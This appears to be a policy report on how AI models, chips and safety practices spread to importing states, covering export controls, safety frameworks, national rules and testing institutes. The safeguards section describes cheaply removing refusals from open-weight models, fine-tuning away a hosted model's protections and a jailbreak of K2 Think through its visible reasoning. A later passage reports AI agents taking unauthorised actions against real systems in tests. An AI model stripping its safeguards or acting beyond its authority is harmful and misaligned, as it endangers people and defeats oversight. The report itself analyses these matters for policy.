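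In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly expect restrictions to cause a delay of a few months at most. They also warn that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could make restrictions ineffective, while investment in defence would still help.

A delay has value only if someone uses the time, and a restriction can stop defenders as well as attackers. The June export order delayed the EU's cybersecurity agency, which did not start testing Mythos until September 2026, about eight weeks before anyone could download a comparable model. An agency can find many flaws in eight weeks, but a hospital may need longer to replace a single vulnerable system.

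Defending against biological attacks may be harder still. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may greatly favour the attacker, so defenders might be unable to protect people even with a better model. A few months' delay would then not be enough, and governments would have a stronger reason to stop the most dangerous models from being published at all.

### Fixed thresholds and the moving frontier

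Toner's argument is about fixed capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a known virus. If an attacker needs only that, it makes no difference that better models exist elsewhere. But in a military contest or a financial market, the side with the better model may win even if both models are very capable.

Chip controls are much better at preserving a lead of this kind. Pilz and colleagues explain that more efficient training lets more actors reach a given level of performance and also lets those with large budgets reach a higher one. The leaders therefore stay ahead even as their old capabilities spread, unless performance reaches a level where further improvement is useless.

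The formula gives an idea of how fast a small state would fall behind. If the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year and the state's budget stays the same, each year's new frontier adds this much to the delay:

ln(3.5) ÷ ln(g)

The delay is 1.2 years if training costs fall 2.8-fold a year, or about six and a half months if they fall tenfold. A state that trained its own models with a budget of $50 million would eventually reach every level the leaders had reached, but each level would take longer than the last.

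### Encryption and satellite navigation

Denying a technology also gives people a reason to build a substitute. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. American companies often sold foreign customers versions with short 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one of these keys in eight days. The government investigated Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer whose free encryption program had spread abroad, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

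By 1999, when the United States still restricted encryption exports, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how court rulings and executive action gradually ended most of the restrictions. This history is a good precedent for controls on published model weights, which anyone can copy, but a poor one for controls on training. A programmer could write strong encryption on an ordinary computer, while training advanced AI takes far more computing power.

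China's alternative to America's GPS satellites took much longer. In 1993 the United States suspected a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons materials to Iran, and the ship was stranded in the Indian Ocean for 24 days. China alleged that the Americans had jammed the ship's GPS. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou and Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation*, China began work on its own system, BeiDou, in 1994. It completed the global version in 2020. By 2017 China had spent billions of dollars on a service it could already use for free, according to a report that year by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. BeiDou's main purpose was to end the Chinese military's reliance on GPS.

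Europe had milder reasons for building its own system, Galileo. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* complains that the military operators of GPS and its Russian counterpart do not guarantee uninterrupted service. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 largely because it feared the practice was encouraging other countries to build their own systems. Europe still pursued Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, a senior Pentagon official, wrote to all 15 EU defence ministers to argue against it, but the EU approved it a few months later (Aviation Today, 2002).

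Once governments had begun to doubt the supplier, they still wanted an alternative even when their access improved. But the United States' system remained dominant for many years. A state that needs 15 or 25 years to replace a supplier remains dependent on it for most of that time.

### Do controls speed up rivals?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American controls may have done this in AI. China's models came closer to the American ones during three years of chip restrictions, and they suggest that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper, more open systems. They also report that after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them because it wanted to create demand for Chinese chips.

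The timing does not show that the controls caused this progress. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022: the chip controls in October and the launch of ChatGPT in November. ChatGPT alone would have given them a strong reason to invest. Beijing's decision on the H200 is better evidence that controls encourage substitutes, but Chinese developers had to make do with weaker chips.

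The evidence that less compute slows a developer is stronger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It considers three ways such companies might make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. The third helps most and might reduce the compute they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Z.ai's chief executive has said that the gap with American AI may be widening.

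Some signs of rapid catching up also look weaker on inspection. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that only ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models at cyberattacks. Its successor came close to Mythos 5 in November, seven months after Anthropic had given its partners the first version of Mythos. That lag is within Amodei's range.

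Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, while giving Beijing a reason to build an industry that will eventually make the controls less effective. That can be worthwhile for Washington if the delay comes at an important time. Cutting off access to a hosted model is usually less worthwhile, because the customer can switch to another supplier within days and will remember being cut off.

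## Whether safety practices spread by the same routes

"Safety" can mean three things when a state acquires AI. Model safeguards are the trained refusals and filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Security protects chips and weights from theft and smuggling. The importing state's own rules and testing determine how a model is checked before a bank or hospital relies on it. A state can easily acquire one of these without the others.

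| Route | Model safeguards | Security | Rules and testing in the importing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | All of them, under the supplier's control | The supplier guards the weights | The buyer needs none |
| Download | Trained refusals, which the user can remove | None, since the weights are public | The user needs none |
| Government chip deal | None, since chips come without a model | Conditions against theft and diversion | Published terms rarely mention them |
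| Rented chips | None | The cloud company's own, plus checks on customers | The customer needs none |
| Hired experts | None directly | Good habits, if the experts have them | Testing skills, if the experts have them |
| Theft | Trained refusals, but no filters | None | None |
| Distillation | Only what the copied answers happen to teach | None | None |

### Safeguards in hosted and downloaded models

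A hosted model keeps its supplier's safeguards because it runs on the supplier's servers. A ministry in Kenya gets the same filters as a company in California. The supplier can tighten them for both overnight, and the ministry has no say in the change. A new filter that Anthropic trained for Fable 5 in June 2026 blocked more harmless programming requests for customers everywhere.

Some suppliers let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, and researchers have used such a service to remove a closed model's protections, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). But the supplier can screen the training data, close the account or withdraw the altered model, none of which is possible with a downloaded copy.

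A downloaded model comes with its trained refusals but without the filters that run on the supplier's servers, and anyone who has a copy can remove the refusals. This has been cheap for years, and one team undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 worth of computing. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes could be enough (recounted in Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

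*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent versions of four open model families, including Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, with their predecessors, and found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer models.

Developers can make safeguards more durable by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and AISI trained small models without text on dangerous biology, and these models resisted much more tampering than models with ordinary safeguards. A determined user can still supply the missing material, but that takes more work and some expertise. A state that downloads such a model gets this protection too, but only if the developer built it in.

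Safeguards may also work less well in an importing state's own language. In a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, testers examined how well two open-weight models followed safety rules in ten languages. They found that the strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A government that relies on a developer's English-language test results may therefore overestimate how safe the model is for its own citizens.

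### Refusals and political slant in national models

A team can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites an experiment in which further training on harmless data made a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. Anyone who adapts a foreign model to a national language trains it further, so the adapted model may refuse fewer dangerous requests than the original.

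Public tests of national models on this point are rare. The best-known case is K2 Think, the Emirati model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The security company Adversa AI got around the model's safeguards within hours of its release, partly by reading its visible reasoning to learn which rules it was following. This showed a weakness in the finished system, but not whether the original Qwen model would have resisted better.

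An importing state with competent engineers can also add safeguards to a model it has downloaded. ETRI, a South Korean government research institute, did this with models that handle both images and text, including versions of Qwen and Gemma. It released six adapted models, which check for about 20 kinds of harmful content, along with a set of test questions. However, anyone who downloads ETRI's versions can remove the added safeguards too.

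A model's weights can also carry political slant. In 2025 CAISI, the American testing institute, tested downloaded DeepSeek models on its own servers, where DeepSeek could not filter their answers. It found the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. CAISI works for a government that competes with China, but others can repeat the test because the weights are public.

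Further training can also change how a model handles censored topics. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions censored in China, and reported almost no loss in the model's general ability. The developers of a national model could do the same, but they have to know which topics to check. They are more likely to think of Taiwan and Tiananmen than of a subtle slant in how the model describes a trade dispute between China and their own country.

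### What chip deals require

The published conditions in American chip deals, including those with Qatar and the UAE, are almost entirely about security rather than testing models for dangerous capabilities. The November 2026 rule on rented chips likewise sets no safety requirement for the models a customer trains.

The American exports program comes slightly closer to spreading safety practices, because each package has to include security for the AI models. That security mainly protects a model from attackers, and the buyer does not learn from it whether the model would help someone design a weapon, or what to do if it did.

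An earlier deal, Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, went further, at least on paper. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments a binding assurance that they would develop AI in a "secure, trusted, and responsible" way. The full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what "responsible" required. The trend has since been toward fewer conditions, and G42 stopped needing chip licences in July 2026.

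Security conditions are easier to enforce than safety conditions, which partly explains why they dominate. An inspector can count chips and compare serial numbers with an invoice, but governments do not agree on how to measure a model's safety. The US federal government also asks but does not require American developers to test their models before release, so it would be awkward to demand such testing from the United Arab Emirates.

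### Companies that signed the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds of unacceptable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

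Six of the 16 came from importing states. The research organisation METR tracks who has published a framework, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published frameworks on nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of weights and conditions for stopping development. The table shows the position in December 2025.

| Company | State | Framework | Common elements, out of nine |
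|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | Published | 9 |
| Naver | South Korea | Published | 5 |
| Cohere | Canada | Published | 4 |
| Samsung | South Korea | Only for AI that runs on devices | Not compared |
| Mistral | France | Not published | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Not published | – |

G42 (2025) published its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the deadline. It set up a governance board to oversee compliance and promised independent audits. The framework covers help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and one threshold is whether a model could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon. G42's framework had all nine elements, and the only other companies whose policies did were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia's policy had five and xAI's had six.

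G42 is therefore the clearest case of a company in an importing state adopting the leading developers' practice, and its partnership with Microsoft is a plausible reason. METR compared the promises in the documents but did not check whether companies keep them. G42 had little to lose by signing, because it was not training models near the frontier. Its promises will matter more if it uses its new access to chips to train larger models.

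The Technology Innovation Institute is in the same city and signed the same commitments, but 19 months later it was still on METR's list of companies without a framework. When it signed, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and said it would keep its Falcon models open source, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024). Security is hard to combine with open release because the institute cannot enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download. Its later models were mostly small, which makes severe risks less likely, but the commitments still apply.

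Naver's first safety framework followed the leading developers' approach in some respects. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* called for evaluating the company's most advanced systems every three months, or whenever their performance rose sixfold. It named loss of control and help with biochemical weapons as risks, but according to METR it had no detailed capability thresholds or protections for model weights.

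In July 2026 Naver replaced it with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (NAVER, 2026), which contains a new classification of risks, an impact assessment and a chapter on communicating with users. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework*, describes the change as a move from managing technical models to managing whole services, such as Naver's shopping agent. This suits a company whose customers mostly encounter AI through its search and shopping pages. It also suggests that companies in importing states adapt their safety practices to the products they sell, so those practices may shift away from the catastrophic risks that concerned the Seoul signatories.

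The record of Chinese suppliers also matters to importing states, because many use Chinese models. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the commitments in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but none of the three had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate domestic commitments on testing and transparency.

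### Rules in twenty importing jurisdictions

Company promises would matter less if importing states had strong rules of their own. Between June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, for rules aimed at general-purpose AI, which includes frontier models. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, test models or check claims about them, and report serious incidents. They also looked for prohibitions and ways to detect breaches. They worked from the original texts, recorded where they found nothing, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction.

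The 101 relevant documents contained 382 provisions, of which only 85, or 22 per cent, were binding. The EU (26) and Brazil (18) had more than half of the binding provisions, while about half the jurisdictions had none of their own. South Africa had no relevant provisions, binding or otherwise, because it had withdrawn its only draft policy in April.

The gap between activity and obligation is widest in testing. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, six were in binding law, and only two of those applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. Schwab and colleagues count both in their detailed findings but mention only the EU's in their abstract. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require organisations to assess themselves.

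Most of the documents also name a kind of test without saying what counts as passing. Only two provisions cover how much a model adds to what a person could already do without it, which is the most useful thing to know when assessing whether a model helps with weapons. Four cover whether people can stop or override a system, and three of those come from the Australian state of New South Wales.

Rules on reporting incidents are even more limited. Outside the EU, no model developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident. India's five reporting provisions cover groups such as users, suppliers and online platforms, but not model developers. If the same model failed in hospitals in three countries, no authority in the study would be responsible for connecting the cases.

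The UAE has received more American chips than most importing states, but so far this has not brought binding rules for the companies that will train models on them. It has 32 provisions in the study, none of which cover incident reporting. The only two that are binding are in the data-protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai. This could change, because in June 2026 the UAE created a federal authority for AI and data with enforcement powers.

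Importing states have borrowed more of their AI rules from the EU than from the US or China. Chile's draft law closely follows the EU's, and Switzerland, which has hardly any rules on general-purpose AI, appears to rely on the EU's law applying to foreign suppliers. But apart from South Korea, the states that copied the EU mostly adopted its list of risky uses without its separate duties for powerful models. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted strict duties for developers, but none has passed them. Two Chilean experts expected Chile's bill to go no further in its present form.

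Even the two laws that bind developers do not cover the same models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. South Korea sets the threshold at 10^26 and covers only models that are also state of the art and pose a severe risk. A developer whose model fell between the two thresholds would therefore have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

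Some of these results follow from the method. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from EU law, so the EU was likely to score well. They left out defence and national security, where rules are often secret, and recorded what the texts require rather than what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The study classes guidance from the UAE's central bank as soft law, but a bank that ignored it could lose its licence.

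Rules made in an importing market may also change how producers build models. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of the EU's effect. In one, a developer sells the same model everywhere and writes extra paperwork only for Europe, so other countries gain little. In the other, the developer finds a separate European model too expensive and adopts the EU's safety measures everywhere. Developers are more likely to apply safeguards everywhere if they build them in during training, and more likely to limit reports and risk assessments to Europe.

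### Testing institutes and access to models

Methods for testing AI have spread more widely than requirements to use them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China, India and the UAE are not members. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Testing remained its main work, though the new name dropped the word "safety".

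The members compare methods by running tests together. After the exercise on languages, they ran one on AI agents covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how to choose a test, draw out a model's full ability and make results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

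France's institute published separate advice for testers with little money or computing power. The institute recommends working out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then starting with cheap tests. Small states can use this advice immediately, even if they don't belong to the network.

But testers also need access to a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas developers decide who may examine a closed model before release, and the US government increasingly influences that decision. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The June 2026 executive order provides for the US government to preview models before any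 other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

Britain has the best access of any importing state, but it nearly lost that access in 2026. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had checked them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic then withheld a Mythos model from the institute. The US government reversed its position in October, and *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) interpreted this as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work.

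Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. When asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Other members have less to lose. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, a Singaporean minister told parliament in May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume it would always get new models early. Japan later got access to Mythos for cyber defence, Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* reported, but the access was for fixing its own software, not for judging whether Anthropic should release the model.

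Membership of the network had not protected any of the delegates at the Seoul meeting from the June order, and they asked for earlier information from the US government before it restricts a model again. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, described their unease to Yoo (2026) in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

One state's early access to models can also help other states. In July 2026 AISI disclosed 19 cases in which AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems or people during its tests. Governments with no access to those models could read the findings and take precautions. But most institutes that find a problem in testing can only publish the result. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body that evaluates AI, and of these bodies only the EU's AI Office can act on its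 findings.

### The Paris Call, the United Nations and China's offers

Governments tried to widen this cooperation on 9 November 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Shared warnings would fill a gap in most importing states' rules. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so those states may never receive warnings about many of the models in use.

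On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN includes the states that are missing from the institute network and from the Paris Call. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the proposal depends on his successor and on governments that have not yet agreed to it.

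China presents its own offer mainly as help with development. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, it promises poorer countries support with infrastructure, training and open-source technology. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai at the same time. The plan also covers safety, calling for risk assessments, a system for testing AI and the sharing of information about threats. But these are general aims for all countries, and China does not make its help conditional on meeting them.

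### Does access give suppliers leverage for safety?

The plans for an international AI agency assume that states will promise to follow safety rules in return for chips or models, since a supplier can refuse further shipments to a state that breaks its promises. A state that downloads its AI has not made such promises.

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University would use access to customers in the same way. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that the United States should require any model sold or offered there, including Chinese open-weight ones, to comply with its safety rules. Removing a model from websites and cloud services would not stop every attacker, but he thinks it would deter ordinary companies from using the model and give China a reason to cooperate. An importing market as large as the EU could try something similar, but most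 states have too few customers for a developer to mind losing them.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to AI can make its use less safe. If a state cannot get a well-governed model, its companies and officials will use another one, perhaps from a supplier with weaker safeguards or on a private machine that nobody monitors. He cites smuggled Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million, the more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools.

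This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but it is weaker evidence that they end up less safe. The survey was about employers' bans on public AI tools, and many of those tools are hosted services that keep their supplier's safeguards. Hugging Face would probably have grown without any export controls. Gomes also accepts that restriction does less harm when users have a good alternative, such as a monitored cloud service at a subsidised price.

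Foreign defenders who could not get Mythos 5 after the June 2026 order could download Kimi K3.1 Pro by November and use it without Anthropic's monitoring. Gomes fears this kind of substitution. But European institutions kept asking for Mythos, and nobody has shown how many of those who were refused it used a Chinese model instead.

Competition between suppliers may also weaken safety conditions, because a buyer with two offers can choose the one with fewer demands, and each supplier knows this. The Trump administration gave that reason for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, and the UAE, which had Chinese alternatives, got chips with fewer conditions than before. Washington's safety review also leaves out open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies campaigned against restricting them, according to MacCarthy.

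ORF Middle East observes that once a cheap open-weight model is good enough for most office work, price largely decides which model a company buys. Safety testing costs money, and its benefits often go to people other than the buyer. If most customers choose on price, a supplier gains little from being more careful than its competitors.

Competition has not always had that effect. When Anthropic opened an office in Singapore in October 2026, it signed an agreement with the government on AI safety, model evaluation and incident response (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). Anthropic promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*), offering safety cooperation to a government that wanted it. The agreement is only a memorandum of understanding, but it suggests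 that importing states can ask suppliers for safety measures as well as receive demands from them.

G42 is the best evidence for the leverage argument. It cut its Chinese ties, which was a condition of getting American technology, and then published a safety framework as complete as those of the leading developers. It may have published the framework voluntarily to reassure its American partners. Either way, the case shows that an importing state's main AI company will change its behaviour if it wants chips badly enough.

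The United States has mostly used its leverage for purposes other than safety, so there is little evidence of what would happen if it asked buyers to adopt safety practices. A modest request would be the easiest to try. For example, a chip licence could require the buyer to report serious incidents and to let an independent institute test any large model it trains. Neither condition would be much of a burden. If a Gulf government refused them and bought from Huawei instead, that would be better evidence for the competition argument than any so far.
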